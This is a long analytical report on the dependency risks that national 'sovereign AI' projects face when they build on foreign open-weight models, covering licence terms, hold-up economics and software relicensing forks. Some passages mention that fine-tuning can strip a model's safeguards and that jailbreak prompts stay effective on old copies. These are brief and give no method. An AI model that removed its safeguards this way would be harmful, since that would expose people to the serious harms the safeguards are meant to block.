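# Dependency risk when national AI systems are built on foreign open-weight models

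## What a country depends on when it builds on foreign open weights

Many governments that want their own AI model start from one that a foreign company has trained. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT all use Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets others download (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT draw on models from the French firm Mistral. In each case, a domestic team trains the foreign model further on the country's own language and documents.

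Projects like these are called sovereign AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index maintained by the Center for a New American Security, lists several motives for them: protecting sensitive data, stimulating the economy, serving local languages, and escaping dependence on the United States or China. Building on foreign open weights fits awkwardly with the last motive, because the national model starts from a foreign supplier's model.

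A country that has a foreign model's files may still rely on things that the developer or its government can take away. This dependence matters for safety as well as industrial policy. The model comes with its developer's safeguards, meaning the training or filtering intended to stop it from helping with serious harm. An adopter with its own copy can keep, remove or replace those safeguards, and its choice may depend on how much it still needs from the developer.

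### Weights, base models and licences

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines as the learned parameters that determine the model's behaviour. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent answers.

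Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send in text and get replies. Others publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. A hosted provider can cut off a customer within hours, whereas the user of an open-weight model keeps a copy on machines it controls. For that reason, Chatham House considers foreign open models a much better foundation for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, though it warns that the open models may still create a dependence.

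Anyone can train the published model further. This post-training costs a small fraction of the original training and can teach the model better Indonesian or the conventions of Greek legal drafting. It can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since much of that behavior is stored in the same weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, names such fine-tuning as one way around built-in safeguards. The download usually comes without the training data, much of the training recipe, or the computing cluster, so an adopter can alter the model but can't make its successor.

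A licence is the developer's permission to copy, change and pass on the file, subject to any conditions the developer sets. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is among the most permissive. It is a software licence, but some AI developers also use it for weights. Under it, each contributor grants every user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. A user who passes the work on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed.

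A base model's licence terms can also bind people who use models built from it. Chavez counted 50 government-backed language-model projects in data to January 2026. Of these, 43 had released their weights in some open form or had announced that they would, and those that started from an existing base generally released under the base's licence. Meta's licence conditions can therefore bind a company in Santiago or Jakarta that has never dealt with Meta.

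If a developer releases later versions on worse terms, users of an earlier, freely licensed version can keep developing it themselves, which programmers call forking. Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis were all forked after licence changes. Forking is a weaker remedy for a model than for a program. Programmers can read source code and add features by hand, but making a model substantially more capable takes data and computing power on a scale that most adopters chose a foreign model to avoid.

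### Four things an adopter can lose

Under the Apache terms, a country is less likely to lose the right to use the copy it holds than anything else it depends on, because the copyright permission has no expiry date and the developer can't revoke it. However, a user who sues anyone on the ground that the work infringes a patent loses its own patent licence for that work on the day it files. The terms also give no general right to the developer's trademarks, so a ministry can run the model but isn't free to sell it under the developer's brand. Other licences are more restrictive, and some developers attach a use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds everyone who holds the weights.

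Physical possession of the weights is even harder to undo. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Microsoft had no means of deleting the copies on other people's disks. The episode does not show how a court would treat those copies, which a ministry, unlike an anonymous uploader, has to consider.

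The Apache license does not oblige a developer to release a successor to a model, or to release it on the same terms. A developer can therefore stop publishing the weights of newer models (supply withdrawal) without breaking any promise. Meta and Alibaba have both withheld the weights of flagship models.

An adopter also depends on support and distribution: the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run them, and the software tools that load and tune them. The Apache terms disclaim all warranties and nearly all liability, so nobody is obliged to fix a serious flaw in the model. The adopter's exposure depends on how it stores and runs the model, which has little to do with the licence. A ministry with the weights on its own servers is barely affected if a hosting site removes them. If it runs the same model through a foreign cloud company, it has hosted access in practice, whatever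 the licence allows.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to address this worry. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed these services in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and concluded that they often rearrange dependence without removing it. For example, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read the promise as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies, which seems right, since the promise would be unnecessary if no such order could be issued.

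Finally, the country depends on permission from the developer's government. That government can use export controls to forbid its firms to supply a technology abroad without a permit, and a developer's licence can't override such a ban. The clearest case so far involves hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia's chips. With open weights, a government can stop a firm from publishing its next model or from helping foreign users with the current one, but recovering weights that a ministry in another country has already downloaded is far harder.

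### A ministry whose supplier closes the next version

Suppose a ministry runs an assistant for its civil servants on an Apache-licensed model about as capable as the July 2025 reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In May 2026 the developer launches a successor, roughly as capable as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, but offers it only as a hosted service.

The next morning the assistant works exactly as before. The ministry still has the legal right to tune the model, copy it to other departments and publish its own version.

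The loss builds up slowly, at a rate that can be roughly estimated. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. It estimates that the best available score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points.

| Model | Released | Score | Points above the ministry's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
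| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version (the ministry's held copy) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights, from China's Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (standing in for the closed successor) | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed, from Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 17.7 |

When the ministry downloaded its copy, the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored less than 3 points higher. Eleven months later, the best model was Claude Fable 5, and the gap was nearly 18 points. The straight-line trend would have given a gap of about 15, so the gap grew faster than usual that year. The scores have error margins of a few points, but even taking the low end of the range for Claude Fable 5 and the high end for the ministry's copy, the gap is almost 12 points.

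The supplier is responsible for only part of that gap. The ministry can recover 6 of the 18 points by switching to Kimi K2.6, which anyone may download, though it would have to repeat its post-training and tests. The other 11 or 12 points separate a leading open-weight model from the leading closed one, and they affect every adopter that insists on holding its own weights, whichever developer it chose. Epoch AI estimated that this general lag averaged four months, or 8 points, over the first five months of 2026. A single developer's withdrawal therefore leaves an adopter with roughly the work of switching base models once, as long as other developers keep publishing. If they all stopped, the adopter would have nothing to switch to and the gap would widen every month.

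Whether an older model is a problem for the ministry depends on the task. A model that translates forms adequately in 2025 will translate them just as well in 2027, and a general score across mostly technical tests may be a poor measure of how well a model handles Bulgarian case law. A model's age matters more when the task involves an opponent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A ministry that defends its network with a two-year-old model faces attackers who can use newer ones. Closed models also have a longer lead in cybersecurity, which Epoch AI estimated that same month at six to seven months.

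### Hold-up and second-sourcing

Economists worked out the logic of this position decades ago, with printing presses. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine an owner who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and hauling it away would salvage the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The next most interested publisher at that location would pay $3,500. Before the press goes in, the owner can refuse any offer below $5,500. Afterwards the publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting. The amount at risk is the agreed price less the next best offer:

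$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

This is hold-up, a term that Klein and colleagues credit to the economist Victor Goldberg. It means that one side worsens the terms after the other has committed itself. The press owner can also do this to a newspaper that can't miss an edition, by inventing a breakdown and asking for more money. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait a week and use any press in the country, generally don't.

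Hold-up can occur even when suppliers compete at the start, because a buyer that builds everything around one supplier's product may be left with only that supplier. For a national model, the cost of switching takes the place of the $2,000. If moving to an equally good free base would cost a ministry $2 million in new training and testing, its present developer could charge up to about $2 million for the next version before the ministry would do better to leave. The developer could also impose stricter conditions or demand data. It can't do this for the copy the ministry already holds, because an irrevocable licence has settled the terms.

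Klein and colleagues describe two remedies. The buyer can own the asset, which for AI means training a model from scratch, as South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland have done. Or it can rely on a long-term contract, either enforced by a court or unwritten and upheld because a supplier who cheats loses future business. The unwritten kind looks weak here because most adopters of open weights pay the developer nothing and can withdraw little beyond goodwill and market share. Klein and colleagues also expect wary buyers to keep standby facilities and to invest less in anything tied to one supplier. Adopters do the same when they keep their training data in a form that suits any base model and occasionally test a second one.

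Hold-up is also a problem for suppliers, because buyers who expect it won't commit. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models a monopolist whose customers must spend money to start using its product. The monopolist can't credibly promise low prices for later, because it will want to charge more once customers have spent that money. When these setup costs are large, it can earn more by arranging in advance for competitors to enter after customers have adopted the product. This arrangement, called second-sourcing, makes the supplier replaceable, so buyers are more willing to depend on it. When setup costs are small, the monopolist typically earns as much without the commitment.

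Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, makes a parallel argument about quality. In that model, contracts can specify price but not quality, and buyers have no reason to trust a lone supplier to keep quality up. Licensing competitors makes the supplier's commitment to quality credible and increases demand, sometimes by enough to make licensing worthwhile even where it raises the industry's costs. Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) apply the idea to software and treat a firm's opening of its core technology to rivals as a form of second-sourcing, though in their case the firms sell commercial products and none releases an open one.

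Publishing weights under a permissive licence partly fits this pattern. Any competent company can act as a second source for the released version by hosting it, tuning it and undercutting the developer's own price. But the next version still has only one source, because rivals get the finished weights without the means of producing better ones, and the quality of that next version is what a national programme would most like to have guaranteed. Farrell and Gallini's condition about setup costs also implies that adopters who make their models easy to move from one base to another protect themselves against hold-up but weaken one commercial reason for developers to publish weights at all. Developers have other reasons, so the effect may be small.

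### How many national models use foreign weights

In data to mid-2026, the CNAS index tracks 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from a single project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most of them build data centres or buy computing time. About 63 develop or adapt models. (Taking the index's stated model share of 32 percent of 184 gives 59. The shares for computing, models and data add up to exactly 100 although CNAS counts some projects in more than one category, so they are probably shares of a slightly larger total.)

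In June 2026, only 25 of the 63 projects disclosed their base model, and 14 of those 25 used Llama. Chavez, one of the index's three compilers, gives a finer breakdown for January 2026, when 23 of the 50 model projects then in the index had disclosed a base. Some used several, making 36 uses in all. Llama accounted for 14 of these, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, for 3. American families made up nearly two-thirds of the uses. Llama's figure was 14 in both months, which suggests that few new projects used it in the first half of 2026, though the January figure counts uses and the June figure counts projects.

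Chinese base models came into use late but have since spread. In CNAS's August count, Qwen is used as a base model in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM received direct technical help from the Chinese firm 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base model.

All of these shares cover only projects whose base model is disclosed. Of the 63 projects, 25 have a disclosed base, 21 train from scratch, and the other 17 are unexplained. Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 disclosed projects, or 56 percent. If the 17 unexplained projects were included, its share would be 33 percent (14 of 42) if they all used another base and 74 percent (31 of 42) if they all used Llama. There is no good reason to assume that the unexplained projects resemble the disclosed ones. A government that has promised voters a national model has some incentive not to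 publicize that it is built on a foreign one, and perhaps a stronger incentive if the base is Chinese and the government buys its chips from America. Counting projects also doesn't measure use, since a pilot in one agency counts as much as an assistant for a whole civil service.

CNAS's figures for models trained from scratch also appear inconsistent. Its index page lists 21 such projects in June 2026, which is 33 percent of 63 projects or 36 percent of 59, but its August article puts the share at about 40 percent. The difference probably comes from projects that both train from scratch and use an existing base. In January, 17 projects trained from scratch, 19 used an existing base and 4 did both. If there were still 4 mixed projects in June, and CNAS left them out of the 21 but included them in the percentage, the share would be 25 of 63, or 40 percent. Dividing 21 by the January total of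 50 would also come close, at 42 percent. CNAS doesn't show its calculation, and its June counts support a share of about one-third. The other two-thirds of national model projects either name an existing base, usually a foreign one, or don't say what they started from.

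## Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis: licence changes and the forks that followed

AI developers have been releasing large models for only a few years, so there is little record of how they treat adopters who have come to depend on them. The record is longer for open-source software, where several companies since 2018 have tightened the licence terms of popular programs that other businesses had built on. In three prominent cases, users or rival companies responded by creating a fork that has lasted.

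These disputes nearly always follow the same pattern. A company gives away its program's source code and earns money from paid extras and a hosted version. A much larger cloud company then sells its own hosted version of the free code. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, treat relicensing as the smaller company's attempt to win back some of that income. Their longer study of the three forks, summarised in Fast Wonder Blog's *Freeriding and Rebellion*, found that the companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the terms unilaterally.

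### MongoDB's licence against cloud companies

MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, was the first to change its licence. In October 2018, a year after listing on the stock market, it moved the database from the AGPL, an open-source licence, to the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which it had written itself. Anyone may still run and change SSPL software, but a company that offers it as a service must publish the code of everything it uses to run that service, including its monitoring and backup tools. For a cloud company, that would mean publishing the code for much of its own platform. The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences, doesn't recognise the SSPL as open source.

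Foster (2026) points out in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that no fork of MongoDB followed. Instead, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells DocumentDB, a hosted database compatible with MongoDB. Customers can use it to keep their existing programs without accepting MongoDB's terms.

### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies run over their own documents and logs. On 14 January 2021 its maker, Elastic, announced that the Apache-licensed source code would move to a choice of two licences that are not open source, the SSPL and Elastic's own. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* says the company made the change because cloud companies were selling the product as a service "without contributing back". In its reply, AWS quoted Elastic's April 2018 statement about the same code, that it had not changed the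 Apache licence "and we never will".

Elastic's founder, Shay Banon (2021), said in *License Change Clarification* that the change would not affect paying customers or the vast majority of users, and named the Amazon Elasticsearch Service as an example of a business it would affect. This was plausible, since by Elastic's count over 90 percent of new downloads were already under its own licence. The change was harder on anyone who wanted to stay with the Apache-licensed code. Elastic applied it to every branch it still maintained, so users of older versions kept the Apache terms for their copies but couldn't count on getting later fixes under those terms.

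AWS announced its fork a week after Elastic's announcement, according to Unix Tutorial's *Elastic Licensing and Elasticsearch Forks*. InfoQ (2021) quotes AWS's promise to "create and maintain" an Apache-licensed version. The fork, OpenSearch, appeared on 12 April 2021 and was based on Elasticsearch 7.10.2, which was still under the old licence.

Amazon employees did nearly all of the early work on OpenSearch. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted commits, the individual changes that programmers submit, and identified regular contributors' employers through GitHub profiles, email addresses and manual searches. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80 percent of the added lines, and only two people from elsewhere made ten or more commits. By the year to September 2024, Amazon had 40 regular contributors, and their share of added lines had fallen to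 63 percent. Amazon started with some inside knowledge of Elasticsearch. Nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later worked on OpenSearch, and one of them had left Elastic for Amazon the previous November.

The licence change made almost no difference to who wrote Elasticsearch. Elastic's regular contributors added 96 percent of the new lines in both the year before and the year after. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are both still in use. In September 2024, Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts projects for many companies, a few weeks after Elastic began offering an open-source licence again.

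### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform builds servers and networks from a text file in which engineers describe what they want. On 10 August 2023 its maker, HashiCorp, switched from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License (BSL) for future releases of Terraform and seven other products (HashiCorp, 2023). It complained that other vendors were using the code for their own commercial ends and giving little back.

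The BSL lets anyone run the software in production unless they sell it as a hosted or embedded product that competes with HashiCorp's paid versions. HashiCorp told competitors directly that they also lost the right to use later bug fixes and security patches. BMann Consulting's *Business Source License* sets out HashiCorp's terms, under which each release moves to the Mozilla licence four years after publication, so competitors can use any Terraform release that is at least four years old.

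A group of users from various companies first tried to persuade HashiCorp to reverse its decision with a manifesto, which more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported. By 23 August, the group was planning a fork, as Edge (2023) reported in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*. They announced the fork on 25 August, and it launched under the Linux Foundation as OpenTofu on 5 September.

None of OpenTofu's regular contributors had contributed to Terraform. Foster found 31 people at 11 organisations who made at least five commits in the first year. Ten of them worked at Spacelift and wrote 55 percent of the added lines. Together with employees of Env0 and Scalr, they wrote four-fifths. These three young firms sell tools for running Terraform and are far smaller than Amazon. OpenTofu is therefore the best evidence that a fork can last without a very large company's money, although it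 still needed companies whose revenue depended on the code.

IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025. Terraform has stayed under the BSL. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), which catalogues events in 105 data and AI software projects up to May 2026, lists no return by Terraform to an open-source licence. OpenTofu moved in April 2025 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after cloud software.

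### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. On 20 March 2024 the company behind it, also named Redis, moved all versions from 7.4 onwards from the permissive BSD licence to a choice between the SSPL and the company's own licence, which forbids selling the software as a managed service. In 2018 the company had written that the core program would always remain under the BSD licence.

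Redis (2024) explained that most of its sales went through the largest cloud companies, which were turning its investment into a commodity. These companies would have to negotiate a commercial licence for new versions. Microsoft's *Redis license update* assured customers using its hosted Redis that the new licences did not apply to them and that patches would continue.

Redis also published answers to users' questions, which explain unusually clearly what users kept after the licence change. The change was "not retroactive", so anyone could go on using the older versions indefinitely under the BSD licence. Redis promised critical security patches for them until version 9.0 of its free edition. An organisation could also run the new versions for its own staff without charge, and one division could host them for another. A ministry that used Redis internally therefore lost nothing, but a state-owned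 company that sold hosted Redis to the public would probably have needed a commercial licence.

Valkey, a fork hosted by the Linux Foundation from the start, came eight days after Redis announced its licence change. Unlike Elastic and HashiCorp, Redis had relied heavily on outside contributors. In the year before the change, 12 regular contributors from other employers, including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, made 54 percent of the commits, while six Redis employees made 28 percent. Redis staff added far more lines, though a few very large changes inflated their total. In the six months after the change, no outsider made five or more commits to Redis. Most of those who left moved their work to Valkey.

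Redis didn't need these contributors' consent. Companies that relicense usually rely on a contributor licence agreement, which outsiders sign before the company accepts their code and which lets it reissue their work on new terms. Dmitrenko finds that every licence change in the catalogue, including Redis's, relied on such an agreement. This looks doubtful for Redis, because the company describes the agreement in its own answers as a requirement "going forward", and the BSD licence already allows anyone to build a more restricted version from the code.

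Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies in its first six months. By the end of its first year it had 52 from 13 companies, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. Thirteen of the original 29 were from Amazon, and they made about a third of that group's commits. Two Google employees appear to have written 41 percent of the added lines, but most of that was reformatting, which shows that line counts can be misleading. Foster's method also covers only three cases and mainly one code repository for each project, and it misses planning, documentation and support.

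Both Redis and Valkey remain in use in 2026. Foster reports that all the relicensed programs have lost some users to their forks, and that Terraform and Redis, whose forks began inside a foundation, have lost more. The measure is how often people bookmark or copy each project on GitHub, which indicates the direction of the shift but not market share.

### Whether the forks brought Elastic and Redis back

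In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third option beside its two existing licences, and Banon declared the software open source again. Redis did the same on 1 May 2025, starting with Redis 8. A wider set of cases gives little support for a general rule that forks force companies to return to open-source licences.

| Program | Restriction | Lasting fork | Return to an open-source licence |
|---|---|---|---|
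| MongoDB | October 2018 | None | None by May 2026 |
| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | OpenSearch | August 2024, after 3 years and 7 months |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu | None by May 2026 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey | May 2025, after 13 months |
| InfluxDB | Features moved to a commercial product | None | January 2025 |

Terraform has a fork and hasn't returned to permissive terms. InfluxDB, another database in Dmitrenko's catalogue, did return, although none of the four forks recorded there is of InfluxDB. With only five cases, one of them involving a different sort of restriction, the pattern is weak evidence either way, so the companies' own accounts matter more.

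By Elastic's account, the fork contributed to its return to open source, but not by punishing the company. Soon after the split, Elastic welcomed Amazon's fork and its promise to rename the Amazon Elasticsearch Service, because these would end the confusion between the two products. Slashdot's *Elasticsearch Will Be Open Source Again as CTO Declares Changed Landscape* (2024) reports that Banon attributed the return to better relations with AWS and the growth of Elastic's cloud business. On this account, the fork led Amazon to sell a different product under a different name, as Elastic had wanted, and open-source terms then became safe again. A company would prefer this explanation to admitting defeat, but the delay of more than three years fits it better than it fits a company in a hurry to win users back.

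The evidence that pressure prompted a return to open source is stronger for Redis. The company returned within 13 months, after losing all its regular outside contributors. By then Valkey had the backing of Amazon, Google and Oracle and over 700 contributors, according to OpenUK's *Redis reverts to open source* (2025). In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025), Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, still complained that cloud companies took the profits without contributing in proportion. heise online's *Redis* reports his argument that the 2024 licence change had served its purpose with Amazon and Google, which resembles Elastic's explanation.

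Redis's return to open source also had a personal cause. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, rejoined the company in November 2024 and wrote a major new feature that he wanted to release as open source. LWN's notice of the same title describes him as having led the return, but Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that he couldn't take credit but hoped he had "contributed a little bit". Valkey probably hastened the decision, but nothing on record shows that Redis would have stayed closed without it.

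Neither Elastic nor Redis restored its original terms. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications, which the Apache and BSD licences do not. Users who wanted current software on the old permissive terms had to use OpenSearch or Valkey.

### What relicensing earned, and how often it happens

Relicensing appears to have done little to improve company finances. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined the four relicensing companies that had published accounts: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Their revenue grew at about the same rate after the changes as before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously and Elastic's moderately, while HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

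RedMonk, an analyst firm that has three of the four companies as clients, acknowledges that this can prove little. Confluent changed its licence terms before it went public, so there is no earlier period to compare. No one can observe what would have happened without the change, either. If competition from cloud companies was getting stronger each year, just keeping the old growth rate could have been a success.

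Relicensing doesn't usually drive away a project's developers. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares the years before and after the licence change at MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry. Activity stayed mostly stable or fell modestly, company staff still made most of the commits, and the most active outside contributors did not leave in large numbers. Redis, which did lose many outside contributors, looks like an exception, probably because few of the other projects had many to lose.

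The forks of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis are also exceptions. Foster counted about 18 programs that companies had moved off open-source licences between 2018 and late 2024, and found lasting forks of only five: Elasticsearch, Kibana, Terraform, HashiCorp's Vault and Redis. Those five licence changes were made in three announcements. Users of the other 13 or so programs had to accept the new terms, stay on an old version or switch to a different product. A study of forks alone would therefore make outcomes for dependent users look far better than they are.

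In Dmitrenko's catalogue of 105 projects, 25 suffered at least one harmful change between 2018 and May 2026. These included 23 of the 50 projects controlled by a single venture-backed company (46 percent), but only one of the 40 that belonged to a foundation and had no venture funding. The sample isn't random, since it leans towards commercially visible projects, and Dmitrenko does not claim that venture capital causes the changes.

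In one case, a foundation did stop a licence change in progress. In April 2025 Synadia, the company that develops the messaging program NATS, tried to withdraw it from the CNCF and put it under the BSL. The Linux Foundation owned the program's name. The dispute ended on 1 May, and the core of NATS stayed under the Apache licence.

Companies can also increase their control over open-source software without changing the licence, as they did in 13 of the 29 harmful events in the catalogue. Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, kept the Apache licence but slowed its public releases of source code, so the open version is now several releases behind the commercial one. Users forked Puppet as OpenVox in January 2025. Buoyant kept the source code of its networking tool Linkerd open but reserved the packaged stable releases for customers. Eight months later, the company reported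 that its recurring revenue had doubled and that it had become profitable. One company's report of its own success is weak evidence, but the reported result of restricting releases was better than any RedMonk found for a licence change.

### Forking code and forking weights

This history applies quite well to AI in legal terms, since a copy of a model obtained under the Apache licence is as safe from new conditions as Redis 7.2 was. But it is a poor guide to forking a model in practice, because people who fork a model inherit much less than people who fork software.

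OpenTofu's contributors had the same complete source code that HashiCorp's engineers worked with. Each improvement stayed in the shared code, and the next person built on it. In the first year, 31 regular contributors made 540 commits, and the main expense was their salaries.

People who fork a model get the finished weights, which nobody can read and edit like a program, and little of the data and recipe that produced them. They can post-train the weights or, with more money, continue pretraining on a large body of new text. But if two ministries each do this, they end up with two models and no dependable way to combine their gains. Engineers can average the weights of models that share a base, sometimes with good results, but this is much less reliable than the process Valkey's maintainers routinely use to combine work from a dozen companies.

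A software fork can also remain useful when it develops more slowly than the original. Foster's figures imply that, over roughly the same twelve months to autumn 2024, programmers added about 2.8 million lines to Elasticsearch's main repository and 380,000 to OpenSearch's. Elasticsearch also had about four times as many commits. OpenSearch still remained a serious alternative, presumably because most people who run a search engine mainly need it to keep doing what it already does. A ministry could accept similarly slow development in an AI system that translates forms, but not in one used for cyber defence.

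Weights do need less upkeep than software. Unpatched software becomes dangerous as attackers find holes in it, which is why losing HashiCorp's security fixes threatened its competitors. A file of weights has no network code to attack. The software that runs it does, but much of that is open-source code that other people maintain. The weights' resistance to misuse does tend to weaken over time, though. When somebody finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can train a fix into the next version, but anyone who holds the old copy has to make their own fix or go without.

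It is also hard to see who would finance the fork of a model. OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey all had backing from companies that would have lost business without the code and could maintain it with a few dozen engineers. If Alibaba stopped publishing its Qwen models, the cloud companies that host them would also lose a product, but training a successor would cost them far more than those engineers. They could host another developer's open model instead. AWS's response to MongoDB, a different product that worked with the same programs, is therefore a better guide than its part in Valkey. Help for an adopter would most likely also be a compatible substitute from a second source.

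Adopters of open weights also have less leverage over the developer. Outside contributors had made more than half of the commits to Redis, and they could take their labour elsewhere when they left. Governments that build on Llama or Qwen do little of the work on the next version, so a developer that stops publishing its weights keeps its whole workforce.

The harm would also fall on different users. The software companies aimed their new terms at competitors and left nearly everyone else alone. Speaking for Redis, Messick compared this approach to Meta's Llama licence in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*. A developer that keeps its next weights on its own servers shuts out both Amazon and a ministry that wants a copy for internal use. Buoyant's decision about Linkerd is closer to withholding weights than any of the licence changes,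 although Linkerd's users could still build a stable release themselves from the published source code.

Among the software projects, the best protection was a foundation that owned the project's name and drew contributors from many employers. Leading open-weight models have almost nothing like it, since one company typically controls each family and decides alone what to release. Dmitrenko's 46 percent doesn't apply directly to these models, because Meta and Alibaba don't depend on venture capital, and of the nine projects in the catalogue that had an ordinary corporate sponsor, only one suffered a harmful change. To carry on from the last free version of a model, as Valkey did with Redis, a foundation would also need the developer's training data and recipe, and members willing to pay for the computing power to train each new generation.

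## Llama and Gemma: conditions that come with the downloaded weights

Meta's Llama models and the earlier models in Google's Gemma family came with conditions from the start. An adopter that breaks a condition can lose the right to use the copy it has already downloaded. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, by contrast, could tighten their terms only for new releases.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) sets the conditions for the newest Llama family. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. The table compares both with Apache 2.0 and the short MIT licence under which the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model.

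| | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone except the largest platforms and, for multimodal models, EU companies and residents | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Use policy | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| What ends the licence | Any breach, or a lawsuit claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights | Any breach | A patent suit over the work ends the patent licence only | No termination clause |
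| What the user must then delete | Llama | Gemma and everything derived from it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duties when passing on a derived model | Include the licence, show "Built with Llama", start the name with "Llama" | Include the terms and make the use restrictions enforceable | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Keep the notice and licence text |
| Law and courts | California | California | Not specified | Not specified |

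### Who may use Llama 4

A company needs Meta's separate permission to use a Llama model if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release, and Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The clause first appeared with Llama 2 in July 2023, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. The test applies once per version, so a company that grows later keeps its rights to that version but may need permission for the next. Only India and China have more than 700 million people, so the clause hardly affects governments.

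Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so an EU company has no licence to build on either.

The exclusion depends on where a company is based, not where people use the model. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work on these models and sell the resulting product to European customers. An American firm could therefore build an assistant in Berlin and sell it to a German ministry, while a German firm could not build the same assistant. The clause mentions only individuals and companies, so it is unclear whether a ministry or public university in the EU may use the weights itself.

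### What ends the licence

Meta may terminate a Llama licence only when the user is in breach of the agreement. The grant lacks the Apache licence's words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but it stays in force until someone terminates it under the agreement. Google's Gemma terms work the same way.

Any breach, however small, allows the company to terminate the licence and require the user to delete the model. Neither agreement requires the company to give notice or allow time to fix the problem. On paper, a ministry that forgot to display "Built with Llama" would be as exposed as one that used the model to design weapons. A court might well refuse to order deletion over such an omission, but the ministry would have to litigate the question in California.

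The Llama licence also ends automatically on the day a user files a claim that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. Apache's equivalent clause is limited to patents. If a public broadcaster fine-tuned Llama 4 to search its archive and then sued Meta for copying that archive, it would lose its right to run the search tool when it filed the suit. A ministry in the same country would lose its licence too if it and the broadcaster counted as one legal entity.

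After the license terminates, a Llama user must delete the "Llama Materials". Adopters own the changes they make, but this ownership may be of little use, because a fine-tuned model usually consists of Meta's weights with small adjustments throughout. Some tuning methods allow an adopter to store its adjustments in a separate file, which it could keep, but the file would not work without the deleted weights.

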